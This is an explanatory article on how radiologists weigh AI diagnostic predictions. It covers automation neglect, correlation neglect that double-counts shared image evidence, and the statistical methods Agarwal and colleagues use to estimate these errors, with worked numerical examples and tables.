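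If radiologists behave the same way, one person could have a b of 2 when the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and a b of 0.26 when it is 9. A regression that fits a single weight could then give an estimate below one, indicating automation neglect, for someone who over-reacts to weak predictions. The proposition's guarantee covers a decision only if b is below one for the prediction shown, so the AI may still have made some of this radiologist's decisions worse even if their average b is below one.

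## Correlation neglect: counting shared evidence twice

The weight b measures how strongly a radiologist responds to the AI's evidence. So far we have assumed that the update term, which represents this evidence, is correct. But the radiologist may misjudge how much the AI's prediction adds to their own reading, because both are based on the same X-ray.

Suppose an image shows a white patch at the base of one lung. The radiologist notices it and raises their estimate of the probability of pneumonia. The AI responds to the same patch and reports a high probability. If the radiologist then raises the estimate again, as though the AI had found something new, they have counted the patch twice.

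In the radiology experiment, the radiologists' signals overlapped with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues separated cases where the diagnostic standard counts a finding as present from cases where it counts the finding as absent. Within each group, radiologists working without AI gave higher probabilities when the AI's prediction, which they hadn't seen, was higher. This pattern would not appear if the signals were independent given the truth. Shared mistakes can produce it, and so can differences in severity, since radiologists and the AI both detect an obvious pneumonia more easily than a faint one.

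The overlap was only partial, since the radiologists also had useful information that the AI lacked.

### Two ways to calculate the update term

The correct likelihood ratio applies among cases where the radiologist has the same own signal. A radiologist who shows *correlation neglect* uses the ratio for all patients instead, and so treats the two signals as independent given the truth. In odds, the two ratios are:

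correct ratio = odds given both signals / odds from the own signal alone

ratio ignoring overlap = odds reported by the AI / odds from prevalence alone

The second formula assumes that the AI's probabilities match the true frequencies. When the signals are independent given the truth, the two ratios are equal, so ignoring the overlap does no harm.

A radiologist might use the wrong ratio because it requires only the AI's report and the prevalence of the condition. The correct ratio requires knowing how often the condition is present for every pair of probabilities, such as when the radiologist's estimate is 50% and the AI's is 40%. A radiologist could learn this only from many cases with reliable answers.

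### The laboratory experiment

The term comes from economic experiments with much simpler information. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate a hidden number. Four computers each estimated it independently. One group saw all four estimates. Another group saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged that estimate with one other computer's. The researchers explained to participants how the reports were calculated.

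Suppose the first computer's estimate is 200 and the other three are 100, for an average of 125. Participants in the second group see 200, 150, 150 and 150, which average 162.5 because the first computer's estimate is part of all four figures. Both groups have the same information, since participants in the second group can recover each original 100 by doubling 150 and subtracting 200.

Many participants in the second group nevertheless treated the reports as independent, so their answers were too close to the first computer's estimate. People differed widely, and some corrected for the overlap completely. Most participants could do the arithmetic but didn't see that the problem called for it. Drawing their attention to the underlying independent estimates made a large difference.

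A reminder may not be enough in medicine, however. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) found in *AI adoption by human experts* that Danish physicians responded to a redundant signal almost as much as to an independent one, even after learning about the overlap.

Enke and Zimmermann's version of correlation neglect applies to jointly normal signals. People who ignore a positive correlation between such signals over-react. Agarwal and colleagues can't control how a radiologist's signal relates to the AI's, so they allow any form of dependence and call the general error *signal dependence neglect*. Their model also allows it to occur together with automation neglect. In this general form, a person who ignores the dependence may react too much, react too little, or move in the wrong direction.

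### An AI prediction that should lower the estimate

Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. The radiologist puts the probability for one patient at 50%, and the AI puts it at 40%. Both are calibrated, but the radiologist's reading is only a noisier version of what the AI detected in the image. The radiologist's opinion adds nothing to the AI's prediction, so the correct belief is 40%.

A radiologist who treats the signals as independent instead takes the AI's 40% as evidence that the condition is present, because it is well above the prevalence of 15%. Dividing the AI's odds (0.40/0.60) by the prevalence odds (0.15/0.85) gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. The radiologist started at even odds, so the new odds are 3.8, a probability of 79%. With b = 0.26, this evidence counts as a ratio of only about 1.4, and the radiologist's belief rises from 50% to 59%. The value of d makes no difference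 here because the log-odds of 50% are zero.

Both answers are further from 40% than the original 50% was. An example with 1,000 patients whom the radiologist rates at 50% shows why the AI's prediction is evidence against the condition. For simplicity, we assume the AI reports 40% for half of them and 60% for the other half.

| AI's report | With condition | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 300 |
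| 60% | 300 | 200 |
| All | 500 | 500 |

In this group, the AI reports 40% for 200 of the 500 patients with the condition and 300 of the 500 without it. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which lowers the odds. Across all patients, a report of 40% is more common among those with the condition, but the radiologist has already ruled out most of the healthy patients in that wider comparison.

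The example assumes extreme overlap. If the radiologist also had relevant information that the AI lacked, such as a detail in the patient's history, the correct belief could be above 40%, and some upward movement might be justified.

### Three regions

Agarwal and colleagues compare the two likelihood ratios to work out when AI assistance helps someone whose only error is correlation neglect (b and d both equal one). The comparison gives three regions, and the same AI report can fall in any of them. In the next table, prevalence is still 15%, the AI reports 40%, and the radiologist's reading is a noisier version of the AI's. Therefore, in every row, the correct belief is 40% and the ratio ignoring overlap is 3.8.

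| Unaided belief | Correct ratio | Belief after ignoring overlap | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 30% | Right direction, too small |
| 25% | 2 | 56% | Right direction, too large |
| 50% | 0.67 | 79% | Wrong direction |

The radiologist who starts at 10% moves in the right direction but not far enough, stopping at 30% instead of 40%. Correlation neglect causes this under-reaction because the radiologist treats the initial 10% as separate evidence against the condition, even though the AI's prediction already accounts for it. As with automation neglect when d = 1, a move that stops short can't make the decision worse.

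The radiologist at 25% should also move to 40% but overshoots to 56%. Whether this helps depends on the threshold for follow-up. At a threshold of one third, the AI leads the radiologist to recommend follow-up, which is correct. If false positives and false negatives were equally bad, the threshold would be one half, and the AI would turn a correct decision not to follow up into a wrong one.

The radiologist at 50% should move down to 40% but moves up to 79%. If the radiologist crosses a decision threshold by moving up, the new decision is wrong, because the correct belief is still below that threshold. When a radiologist moves in the wrong direction like this, the AI can't improve the decision, although it may leave it unchanged. At a threshold of one third, for example, 40%, 50% and 79% all lead to follow-up.

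In the experiment, AI assistance did make radiologists more accurate in the first region and less accurate in the third.

Correlation neglect can also explain why radiologists raised their probabilities, instead of lowering them, when the AI reported between 20% and 60%. Nearly all of these predictions are above the prevalence of the two main findings, so they look like evidence of disease. Automation neglect with d = 1 can't explain the increase, because it only makes the correct update smaller.

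### Why a small weight on the AI does not guarantee safety

With the correct update term and d = 1, giving the AI too little weight can never make a decision worse. Agarwal and colleagues' second proposition shows that this no longer holds under correlation neglect. For any positive b and d, and any threshold, some combination of signals makes the decision with AI worse than the decision without it.

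The proof uses the fact that the two likelihood ratios can differ by any amount. When d equals one, there are three steps:

1. Choose a case where the radiologist's unaided belief is just below the threshold, so the radiologist recommends no follow-up.
2. Choose an AI prediction whose ratio ignoring overlap is large enough to take the radiologist past the threshold, even after the weight b has reduced its effect.
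3. Let the overlap be so great that the correct ratio is close to one. The correct belief then stays below the threshold, and the follow-up is a mistake.

For example, suppose the radiologist already knows everything that the AI's prediction reflects. The prediction is based on a white patch, and the radiologist has seen the same patch and read a note that makes an old scar the likely explanation. The radiologist's belief is 30% and should stay there. With b = 0.26 and a prevalence of 15%, any AI prediction above about 24% pushes the radiologist's belief above a threshold of one third. With b = 0.05, the prediction would have to be above about 79%, but the same mistake is possible unless the radiologist ignores the AI completely.

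A low b does make such mistakes less common. In the next table, the radiologist's reading is again a noisier version of the AI's, prevalence is 15%, d is one and the threshold is one third. All the AI's predictions are below the threshold, so the correct decision is always no follow-up. The last two columns give the range of unaided beliefs for which seeing the prediction leads the radiologist to order unnecessary follow-up.

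| AI's report | Range with b = 1 | Range with b = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% to 33% | 31% to 33% |
| 25% | 21% to 33% | 30% to 33% |
| 30% | 17% to 33% | 28% to 33% |

The lower weight shrinks each range by more than half, but it doesn't remove any of them.

No single weight could correct the error. When the AI reports 40%, the radiologist at 10% would need a b of 1.35 to reach the correct belief, and the radiologist at 25% would need 0.52. The radiologist at 50% would need −0.31, which means treating apparent evidence for the condition as evidence against it. A low positive weight makes this radiologist's move in the wrong direction smaller but can't reverse it.

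A low weight can also lead to the wrong decision. With b = 0.26, the radiologist who starts at 25% moves to only 32% and does not order follow-up that was justified. With full weight, the radiologist would have overshot the correct belief but made the right decision.

### When overlap lowers average accuracy

The second proposition concerns individual cases, whereas *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies average accuracy. In its model, a person and an AI each hold equally informative clues about a yes/no question. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and both kinds of error are equally bad.

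If the person ignores the overlap completely, gives full weight to their own evidence and puts weight b on the AI's, assistance lowers average accuracy when

AI's clues / person's clues < (b + 2 × overlap − 2) / b

Suppose the person has ten clues and the AI has five, four of which the person already has. The left side is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.8. With b = 1, the right side is 0.6, so the AI does harm. The person gains one new clue but counts four old ones twice, which gives any misleading details in those four too much influence. With b = 0.26, the right side is negative, so the AI helps.

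The effects in this example are small. If the clues are strong enough that the person alone is right 76.0% of the time, the model's formulas give 75.8% with the AI at full weight and 76.3% at b = 0.26. Someone who counted each of the eleven distinct clues once would be right 77.1% of the time. The low weight therefore prevents the loss in accuracy but achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain.

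The right side of the condition is positive only if the overlap exceeds 1 − b/2. People who give the AI full weight (b = 1) are therefore harmed on average only if the overlap is above 50%. With b = 0.26, the overlap must be above 87% and the AI must have much less information than the person. Kong and colleagues therefore argue that some distrust can protect people who ignore overlap from a weak, redundant AI. The same distrust wastes information when the AI is strong.

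Kong and colleagues' model also allows people to be partly aware of the overlap, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compare correctly allowing for one's own signal with not allowing for it at all. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. The workers gave the AI only 0.285 of the correct weight, but Kong and colleagues could reject complete correlation neglect. The workers' degree of awareness remains uncertain because the overlap was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, the two AIs used. The results are therefore weak evidence about radiologists, who examine the same image as the AI.

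A more capable AI would not necessarily overlap less with what the radiologist already knows. In the model of Amin and colleagues, an AI improves by picking up more clues at random from a fixed pool, so the share of its clues that the person already has stays about the same. The overlap changes if the AI gets a different kind of information. For instance, giving it the patient's clinical history could make its predictions more accurate but also increase the overlap, since radiologists usually read the history too. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which could make its assistance more useful even if its own accuracy did not improve.

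## Estimating the two errors from radiologists' reports

To detect an error, researchers need to know both the radiologist's answers and how often the condition is present in similar cases. From the answers alone, they can't tell whether a radiologist who moves from 20% to 31% after seeing the AI's prediction is underweighting strong evidence or has judged correctly that the prediction adds little to what they already know. As Kovach and colleagues point out, if nothing restricts how the AI's prediction is related to the radiologist's own information, correct updating can explain any pair of before and after probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%.

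Agarwal and colleagues therefore work with four pieces of data:

- the probability that a radiologist reports without the AI
- the probability that the same radiologist reports for the same case with the AI
- the AI's own probability
- the diagnostic standard

There are 11,420 such sets for the two main findings, all from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients both with and without AI. The researchers can't observe a radiologist's own signal, so they have to use the unaided report as a proxy, which causes most of the difficulties.

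### Turning the update term into a prediction problem

To estimate the update term directly, the researchers would have to ask how often the AI reports about 40% for patients who have the condition and whom this radiologist rates at 50%, and then ask the same about patients without the condition. Very few cases would match. Bayes' rule offers an easier route. In logarithms, the formula for the correct ratio becomes a difference:

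update term = log-odds given both signals − log-odds from the own signal alone

The radiologist has already supplied the second part by reporting a probability without the AI. Only the first part remains to be estimated, which is how often the condition is present for a given combination of the radiologist's and the AI's numbers.

For someone who ignores overlap, the update term is the AI's log-odds minus the log-odds from prevalence. The two update terms sometimes imply moves in opposite directions, as they did for the radiologist whose own estimate was 50% and who saw the AI's 40%, so the reports can show which term fits a radiologist better.

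### Predicting the diagnostic standard

Agarwal and colleagues estimate the log-odds given both signals by training a statistical model to predict the diagnostic standard from the unaided report and the AI's prediction. They use *gradient-boosted trees*. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes/no questions. The first question might be whether the AI's probability is above 30%, and the next whether the radiologist's is above 15%. The tree then predicts a probability for each resulting group. One small tree predicts crudely, so boosting adds trees one at a time, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and applies only a fraction of each correction. The researchers tried trees two to five questions deep, and models with 100, 300 or 500 trees.

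Trees are more flexible than a simple formula. They can learn from the data that an AI prediction of 40% may be reassuring about a patient whom the radiologist rated at 50% and worrying about one rated at 10%. The researchers train separate models for each finding, and for readings with and without clinical history. They also include the radiologist's identity, since 20% from one radiologist can mean something different from 20% from another.

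A flexible model can memorise its data. Each model is trained on 7,625 observations, but the experiment had only 324 patients, and on average only about 48 of them have a given main finding. The AI's predictions for a patient are the same in every reading, so a model trained on one reading could use them to identify the patient in another and reproduce the right answer.

The researchers prevent this with *cross-validation* by patient. They divide the patients into 20 groups, train the model on 19 of them, predict the diagnostic standard for the remaining group, and repeat until every group has predictions. Each patient's predictions in the update term therefore come from a model that was not trained on that patient.

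They also impose *monotonicity*, so the predicted probability can't fall when the radiologist's or the AI's probability rises. Without this constraint, a few unusual patients could make the predicted probability lower when the AI reports 45% than when it reports 40%. The constraint is reasonable for a single finding, but it isn't always correct. If some shadow misleads radiologists much more than it misleads the AI, a high probability from the radiologist and a moderate one from the AI may indicate the shadow rather than disease. The constraint is harder to defend when the model also uses probabilities for other findings, because evidence for one diagnosis can be evidence against another.

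### Three rival update terms

Agarwal and colleagues then compare three versions of the updating equation, which differ in what the radiologist takes into account when judging how much the AI's prediction adds.

| Version | Update term |
|---|---|
| Ignores overlap | Log-odds given the AI's prediction for this finding, minus log-odds from prevalence |
| Allows for the own reading of this finding | Log-odds given both probabilities for this finding, minus own log-odds |
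| Allows for all findings | Log-odds given both sets of probabilities for every finding, minus own log-odds |

The last version is included because findings are related. For example, a radiologist who notices fluid around the lungs has reason to suspect an enlarged heart. This version is the Bayesian benchmark when b and d both equal one. The researchers estimate b and d separately for each version, so automation neglect can appear in any of them, but only the version that ignores overlap contains correlation neglect.

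No version describes a radiologist who allows for only part of the overlap, such as half. If radiologists behave that way, comparing the versions can only show which one comes closest. Kong and colleagues instead estimate the degree of awareness by comparing people from the same pool who use two AIs with different overlap. People who allow for overlap give less weight to the AI that overlaps more with what they know, while people who ignore it give both AIs the same weight. This works well only if the overlaps differ a lot, and in the ChatBench data both were small. Kong and colleagues suggest applying their framework to the radiology experiment. That experiment used only one AI, so the overlap would have to differ in some other way, perhaps between findings.

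### Other radiologists' readings as instruments

A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may report 20% the first time and 30% the second. The unaided report is therefore a noisy measure of what the radiologist knew when reading with the AI.

Noise in an explanatory variable makes its estimated effect too small. Suppose three quarters of the variation in unaided log-odds reflects real differences between cases and one quarter is noise. In a regression on that variable alone, radiologists whose true d is 1 would appear to have a d of 0.75. Noise can also distort the AI's estimated weight, because the AI's prediction tends to match the radiologist's real opinion and so picks up some of the effect of that opinion that the noisy report doesn't capture. In the version that ignores overlap, this makes b too high and d too low, which would hide automation neglect.

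Economists deal with this problem by using an *instrument*, a variable that is related to the quantity they want to measure but not to the noise in their measurement. Agarwal and colleagues use other radiologists' readings of the same case, because those radiologists saw the same white patch but didn't share the first radiologist's momentary slip. In effect, the regression uses only the part of the unaided report that the other readings can predict. The other readings predict it well. The usual statistic for the strength of instruments is about 280 for the own-signal term, and economists generally worry when it is below 10.

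An instrument must also have no separate connection to the final report. This condition could fail if seeing the AI's prediction makes radiologists look again and notice shadows that most of their colleagues had already seen. Their final reports would then follow their colleagues' readings more closely than their first reports did, and the estimate of d would be too high, exaggerating automation neglect. The design in which radiologists always read with AI second is the most vulnerable to this problem.

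The trees also make errors, and the instruments may not remove them, because an error about a patient may recur across every radiologist's reading of that patient. Agarwal and colleagues argue that these errors don't reduce b or d because they are *Berkson errors*, meaning that the correct value varies around the measurement, rather than the measurement around the correct value as with ordinary noise. If the trees give a group of cases the same update term, and the correct terms are spread evenly around it, the errors cancel within the group and the estimated weights are still right.

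This describes a model that is too coarse well, but it is less accurate for a model that has learned chance patterns from a few dozen positive patients, because those errors behave more like ordinary noise. They would do the most damage to the versions that allow for overlap, which need a prediction for every combination of the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities. The version that ignores overlap needs only the frequency of the condition at each AI probability.

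### Choosing the weights and the model

If a version of the equation is right, and b and d have their correct values, nothing in the instruments should predict the remaining errors. Agarwal and colleagues express this as five conditions. One is that the errors average zero. The other four are that the errors are unrelated to:

- the AI's log-odds
- the average log-odds from other radiologists' own signals
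- the average update term for other radiologists, calculated from this finding alone
- the same average, calculated from all findings

In real data, no choice of b and d will satisfy all five conditions exactly. The *generalised method of moments* weights the conditions and picks the values that come closest to satisfying them ("moment" is the statistical term for this kind of average). The remaining discrepancy is called the J-statistic. A large J means the instruments can still predict the model's errors, so the model is missing something systematic.

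The researchers compare the versions with the Rivers-Vuong test because no version is a special case of another, so they can't simply test whether an extra term in the equation equals zero. The null hypothesis is that two versions fit equally well, and the test checks whether the difference in J is larger than chance would explain. J was 3.25 for the version that ignores overlap, 32.22 for the version that allows for overlap with the radiologist's own reading of the same finding, and 29.27 for the version that allows for overlap with the readings of all findings. The test clearly favours the version that ignores overlap over each of the others, but can't distinguish between those two.

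The test depends on how much weight each condition gets. Agarwal and colleagues use the same weights for all three versions so that the J-statistics are comparable. In the earlier revision of November 2025, they instead took the weights from a first round of estimates and used a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, in place of boosted trees. The same version fit best, with nearly identical values of b and d.

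Another method, empirical likelihood, needs no weights on the conditions and also selects the version that ignores overlap. But the two methods give very different estimates for the version whose equation allows for all findings, where b is 0.53 by the main method and about zero by empirical likelihood. That version's estimates are therefore a poor guide to how much radiologists would neglect the AI if they handled overlap correctly.

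A model can win this test and still be wrong, because the test only compares it with the chosen alternatives. Kovach and colleagues note that the first draft of the radiology paper also compared the winning version with eleven other models of updating. The August 2026 revision considers a radiologist who reports the higher of two probabilities, their own or the AI's, perhaps for fear of liability over a missed finding. Such a radiologist would never lower a probability after seeing the AI's. The radiologists in the study did so on average when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so this rule can't explain their behaviour.

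### What the unaided reports must capture

To calculate the correct update term, Agarwal and colleagues need an *identifying assumption*, one that lets them infer something they can't observe. They assume that once we know the truth and the radiologist's reported probabilities, nothing else in the radiologist's signal would help predict the AI's signal. The reports must therefore capture everything the two signals share.

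This would hold if the radiologist's own signal were a single quantity, such as the overall strength of the evidence, and the reported probability always rose with it. But a radiologist can arrive at the same probability in different ways. Suppose a radiologist reports 20% for two patients, Ana and Ben, who both have a white patch on the X-ray. The radiologist overlooked Ana's patch. They saw Ben's clearly, but his history suggests that it is an old scar. The AI, which has only the images, reports 70% for both.

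The AI's prediction should change the radiologist's mind about Ana but not about Ben. The trees receive the same two numbers for both patients, 20% and 70%, so they may produce the same moderate update for both. A radiologist who rightly stays at 20% for Ben would then appear to neglect the AI, and one who rightly makes a large change for Ana would appear to over-react.

To reduce this problem, the version that allows for all findings uses the radiologist's whole set of probabilities, because a radiologist who recognised Ben's scar may have given different answers about other findings than one who saw nothing. But these probabilities are still a summary and may leave out details that also affected the AI.

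Errors like those for Ana and Ben partly offset each other, because the trees estimate the average result for all patients with the same two numbers. The offset can fail when the reports are noisy or rounded. Radiologists then know things about the image that their unaided reports don't reflect, and the trees attribute some of that knowledge to the AI. As a result, the update term overstates what the AI adds, and b can come out too low, which would make even radiologists who update correctly appear to show automation neglect. The instruments don't solve this problem, because the trees were already fitted to the noisy reports.

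The b of 0.26 in the winning version does not depend on this assumption, since its update term does not use the radiologist's own signal. The comparison between versions does depend on it, because if the trees give a wrong estimate of how much the AI adds to the radiologist's knowledge, the versions that allow for overlap will fit badly even if radiologists do allow for it. The test could then favour correlation neglect partly because the alternative is harder to measure.

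The Bayesian benchmark is less vulnerable to a failure of this assumption. The trees estimate what someone should believe if they know only the two sets of reports and the radiologist's identity. A radiologist who updated correctly would also know whatever the reports left out, and extra information can't raise their expected loss from decisions. So if the assumption fails, the benchmark is more likely to understate than to overstate what radiologists could achieve with the AI.

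### Miscalibrated and truncated reports

The method also treats the unaided report as the correct probability given the radiologist's own signal, although the radiologists' reports were too high on average. Suppose the correct probability is 20% but the radiologist reports 30%. If the AI's evidence should raise the correct probability to 69%, the true likelihood ratio is 9, but starting from the reported 30%, the method would give only 5.25. This error affects the versions that subtract the radiologist's own log-odds but not the update term that ignores overlap, so it too could bias the comparison.

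The version that ignores overlap also fit best when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the unaided reports to match actual frequencies, even though this adjustment makes b and d nearly equal. The choice of version is therefore better supported than the estimated sizes of the weights, and the evidence for automation neglect depends on taking the radiologists' reported probabilities at face value.

Very low and very high reports cause a different problem, because log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. Agarwal and colleagues replace every probability below 5% with 5%, and every probability above 95% with 95%. In log-odds, the step from 5% to 1% is slightly larger than the step from 20% to 5%, but after truncation the first step counts as no change. Missing such steps makes radiologists look less responsive than they are, especially when the AI gives a finding a very low probability. However, the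 researchers also truncate the AI's probabilities, which makes its evidence look weaker and biases the estimate of b in the opposite direction, so the net effect is unclear.

Kovach and colleagues used much wider limits, 0.5% and 99.5%, in their experiment with faces. They point out that, under Bayes' rule, someone who is completely certain should never change their mind. Truncation hides violations of this rule. If a radiologist goes from 0% to 15% after seeing the AI's prediction, the truncated data show an ordinary move from 5% to 15%. That may be the right way to treat a radiologist who uses 0% to mean "very unlikely", but it also removes the evidence that a radiologist who meant 0% literally violated the rule.

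### Choices made during the analysis

Agarwal and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the trees' settings, such as their depth and number, and then built the update term using predictions from the same 20 groups of patients. No model was trained on the patients it predicted, but those patients did influence the choice of settings. The researchers acknowledge that this may cause mild overfitting, which would make the benchmark look somewhat more accurate than it would be for new patients. They say that recruiting radiologists is too expensive to allow a completely separate test set. A second layer of cross-validation could choose the settings without using the patients to be predicted, and it would require more computing but no more radiologists.

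The standard errors are probably too small as well. The researchers allow for correlation between one radiologist's errors across cases, but not between different radiologists' errors on the same patient. They allow for both in their analysis of average effects. Shared errors are plausible because every reading of a patient uses the same AI prediction and diagnostic standard.

The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not how they would estimate the updating model or test its versions against each other. Registering an analysis before seeing the data prevents researchers from trying many methods and reporting only the most striking result. Here they had many choices, including the type of trees, the instruments, the truncation limits and the list of rival models.

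The registered plan did specify which groups of findings the researchers would study. The test favoured the version that ignores overlap both for all the findings with AI predictions and for the radiologists' overall judgement of whether a patient was abnormal. These checks limit the concern, but they use the same radiologists and X-rays as the main analysis, so they can't show whether the result would hold for a new group of doctors.

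## What the estimates show and what the errors cost

All three versions of the updating equation show automation neglect, because the estimated weight on the AI's evidence (b) is well below the weight on the radiologist's own signal (d). Agarwal and colleagues report these estimates for the two main findings, with standard errors in brackets:

| Update term | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
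| Ignores overlap | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.01) | 3.25 |
| Allows for the own reading of this finding | 0.25 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.01) | 32.22 |
| Allows for all findings | 0.53 (0.05) | 1.02 (0.01) | 29.27 |

In the first version radiologists make both errors, and in the other two they only neglect the AI. The first version fits much better, with a J-statistic about a tenth of the others'. If two versions really fitted equally well, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

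The values of b are not directly comparable because each version measures the AI's evidence differently. In the earlier example, the radiologist's belief should fall from 50% to 40% after the AI reports 40%. It rises to 59% if the radiologist ignores the overlap and has a b of 0.26, and falls to 45% if the radiologist allows for the overlap and has a b of 0.53.

### Why the version with both errors fits best

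The versions differ most clearly when the AI reports a probability between 20% and 60%. In this range, the radiologists raised their reports on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. The version that allows for all findings also predicts that their reports would fall.

A d below one could turn the fall into a rise by pulling low probabilities towards 50%. But it would also pull them towards 50% when the AI is confident that a finding is absent, and in those cases the radiologists lowered their reports. Both patterns are hard to match with the correct update term and a single pair of weights.

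The version that ignores overlap matches both, because it treats predictions above the prevalence as evidence for a finding and predictions below it as evidence against. It also reproduces the loss of accuracy in the uncertain range, and the loss it implies is statistically significant at the 1% level for predictions between 20% and 40% and for those between 40% and 60%. Outside this range, all three patterns of updating (correct, neglect alone, and both errors) move reports in the same direction, and the version with both errors usually comes closest to the size of the actual change.

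This describes the data well, but it isn't an independent test, because the researchers estimated the weights from the same radiologists' reports they used to judge the fit.

### Simpler rules that could produce the same pattern

Radiologists might raise their reports after uncertain predictions for reasons other than overlap. They might report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, a rule that Agarwal and colleagues reject, or take a weighted average of the two. The table compares these rules with the selected model (b = 0.26, d = 0.88, overlap ignored) at an assumed prevalence of 15%. The average gives the AI a weight of 18%.

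| Own estimate | AI's report | Selected model | Higher of the two | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 17% | 40% | 15% |
| 20% | 5% | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 40% | 59% | 50% | 48% |

Taking the higher probability never lowers a report, so it can't explain the second row, where the radiologists lowered theirs. It also implies very large increases, as in the first row. A milder asymmetry is harder to exclude. Radiologists who fear liability for a missed finding might respond to evidence in both directions but give more weight to evidence that a finding is present.

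Averaging is a more plausible alternative. Kovach and colleagues point out that the simple rule that described their face experiment so well becomes a weighted average when the AI reports an exact probability. An 18% weight on the AI would shrink the average gap between the radiologists' reports and the AI's by 18%, almost exactly the reduction in the radiologists' experiment. In the first two rows, averaging and the selected model give nearly the same answers.

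The two explanations predict opposite changes in the third row, where the radiologist's estimate is above the AI's and the AI's is above the prevalence. A radiologist who ignores overlap raises their estimate, away from the AI's, while one who averages lowers it towards the AI's. Comparing only such cases would help to separate the two explanations, but the August 2026 revision does not include that comparison.

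Radiologists who double-count evidence need different training from those who average their own probability with the AI's. The first group needs to learn how much the AI's prediction overlaps with their own reading. The second group treats the two probabilities as competing guesses, and would have to learn that two moderately high probabilities can together justify a higher one.

A third possibility is that radiologists took the AI's probabilities too literally. In the first of the experiment's three designs, those probabilities averaged about 31%, roughly twice the frequency of the two main findings as judged by the specialists' standard. An AI report of 40% may have corresponded to a much lower true frequency. Radiologists who took it at face value could have raised their own estimates too much, even if they allowed correctly for overlap. None of the three versions describes this combination,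 so the test can't rule it out.

The face experiment also gives some reason for caution about correlation neglect. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the log-odds equation to their participants' answers, the version that allowed for overlap predicted new answers slightly better than the version that ignored it, with an average squared error of 0.0390 compared with 0.0402. This doesn't overturn the radiology result, but it shows that correlation neglect is not needed to describe every group of people who use AI advice.

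### Other findings and individual radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the estimation for every finding that had an AI prediction and for the radiologists' overall judgement of whether a patient was abnormal. The weights below come from the version that ignores overlap.

| Findings | b | d | J, ignoring overlap | J, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two main findings | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.01) | 3.25 | 32.22 and 29.27 |
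| All findings with AI predictions | 0.26 (0.02) | 1.07 (0.01) | 7.36 | 31.76 and 32.62 |
| Abnormal or not | 0.24 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.04) | 2.97 | 7.86 and 7.22 |

The version that ignores overlap fits best each time, and b hardly changes. This is encouraging, but both extra groups have their own problems.

On average, the specialists counted each finding in the second row as present in 4.3% of cases. Because the researchers truncated probabilities at 5%, even the AI's lowest predictions could not be evidence against a typical finding in this group. The data therefore provide little information about how radiologists respond when the AI's prediction lowers the probability of a rare finding.

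For the overall judgement, the participants and the specialists disagreed about what counts as abnormal. By the participants' average judgement, about 51% of patients were abnormal, compared with 19% by the specialists'. The update terms that allow for overlap use the specialists' standard, so they may fit badly because the participants used a different threshold. In those two versions, b is −0.03 and 0.12, which would mean that radiologists hardly responded to the AI's evidence.

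The estimates describe the group as a whole. When the researchers estimated weights for each radiologist separately, the results varied but centred close to the overall figures. About 48% of radiologists became more accurate on average with the AI's predictions, and experience did not reliably predict which ones. Martin's reanalysis found larger gains among radiologists whose beliefs about their own accuracy were better calibrated.

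### Does automation neglect survive recalibration?

The estimates so far take the radiologists' unaided reports at face value. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the three versions after *recalibrating* those reports to match how often the findings were actually present:

| Update term | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores overlap | 0.60 (0.02) | 0.64 (0.02) | 93.22 |
| Allows for the own reading of this finding | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.90 (0.02) | 551.42 |
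| Allows for all findings | 1.10 (0.11) | 0.89 (0.02) | 419.87 |

The researchers describe their results as robust to recalibration, and the version that ignores overlap does still fit best by a wide margin. But the finding of automation neglect is not robust. After recalibration, the two weights are almost equal in the version that ignores overlap. In the version that allows for all findings, b is even slightly above d, and both are fairly close to one.

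The change in weights can have a large effect on a radiologist's belief. Suppose the radiologist's own evidence justifies a probability of 20%, and the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as having a likelihood ratio of 9. The radiologist's belief rises to only 34% with the original weights, but to 61% with the recalibrated ones. Full weight on both sources would give 69%.

However, the recalibrated estimates are also hard to trust. Every version fits much worse than before, and one likely reason is that the researchers recalibrated only one side of the equation. They corrected the radiologist's unaided report, on the right, but not the report made with AI, on the left.

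A radiologist who ignores the AI and always reports 30% when the correct probability is 20% gives the same report with and without the AI, so d should be one. But after recalibration, the equation has to turn log-odds of −1.39 (20%) into log-odds of −0.85 (30%), which requires a d of 0.61. A radiologist who only over-reports can therefore appear to discount their own evidence heavily.

This could account for much of the fall in d from 0.88 to 0.64. The rise in b is harder to explain, but the regression estimates both weights together and the AI's prediction tends to agree with the radiologist's opinion, so a distorted d can also distort b. Recalibrating both reports would be a cleaner test.

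Until someone does that, both the size and the existence of automation neglect among these radiologists remain uncertain.

### The weight on the radiologist's own signal

The original estimate of d, 0.88, is close to one but twelve standard errors below it, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even when the AI provides no evidence, this weight raises a report from 5% to 7%, from 10% to 13%, and from 20% to 23%. These shifts are small, but they add up because most of the radiologists' reports were low. When a radiologist at 10% sees an AI report of 40%, the selected model predicts a rise to 17%. Nearly three of those seven points come from d and would occur without any evidence from the AI.

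The pull towards 50% can also offset automation neglect. The neglectful radiologist who started at 20% reached only 31% with d = 1 and wrongly recommended no follow-up. With d = 0.88, the same radiologist reaches 34%, just over the threshold, and correctly recommends follow-up.

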